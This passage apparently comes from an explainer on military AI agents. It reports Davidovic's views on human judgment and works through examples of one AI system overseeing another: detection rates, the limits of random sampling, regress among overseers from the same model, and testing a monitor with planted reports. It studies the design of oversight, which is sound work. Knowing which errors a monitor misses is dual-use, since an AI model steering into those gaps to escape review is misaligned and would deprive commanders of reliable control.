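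Such code catches only problems that engineers anticipated, and only in data it can read. If the reservation appears only in a supply officer's message, someone has to enter it in the stock table or an LLM has to interpret it before the code can check it. Fixed checks therefore work better for quantities, dates and forbidden areas than for the enemy's intentions.

She also wants limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. She doesn't specify a distance, because it depends on why people want human judgment. A distant supervisor may be acceptable for safety if tests show that supervision prevents harm. Responsibility requires someone who knew enough about the decision to answer for it. For planning, a workable limit might require a named person to examine the evidence behind every assumption that could reverse the commander's choice. That limit is an extrapolation from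 her proposal, for which she reports no trial.

Her advice fits many of the measures above, since she also wants better testing and recommends training people for more remote roles. It conflicts with them when an army uses a pause or a checkbox to justify using an agent whose selections nobody can examine.

### When software checks software

Davidovic expects that people will need another AI system to supervise such agents. That system would also have to interpret what it observes, so the same problem would arise with the overseer. She leaves open whether such oversight is enough, and notes that some researchers are comfortable with it.

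Suppose an agent discards 10,000 reports, 100 of which matter. A second AI system flags 80 of those 100, along with 2 percent of the rest, or 198 reports. People then have 278 reports to read instead of 10,000, and more than a quarter of them matter. This makes human review much more practical and lets people judge evidence about the enemy again.

Twenty important reports remain among the 9,722 that neither system flagged. If officers read 300 of these at random, they have a better than even chance of finding none of the 20. As the overseer improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find by sampling, and it becomes easier to stop looking. A third AI system could check the second, but someone would have to check the third. If all the systems come from the same model, the extra levels may add little.

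An army can stop this regress by testing the overseer on cases whose answers people already know. In an exercise, it could put 50 important reports into the discarded pile and count how many the overseer flags. If the overseer flags 40, its true detection rate for reports of that kind is probably between 66 and 90 percent, which people can work out without another AI system. The test won't reveal whether the overseer would miss a kind of report that no one thought to plant, such as an engineer's note about the current after heavy rain.
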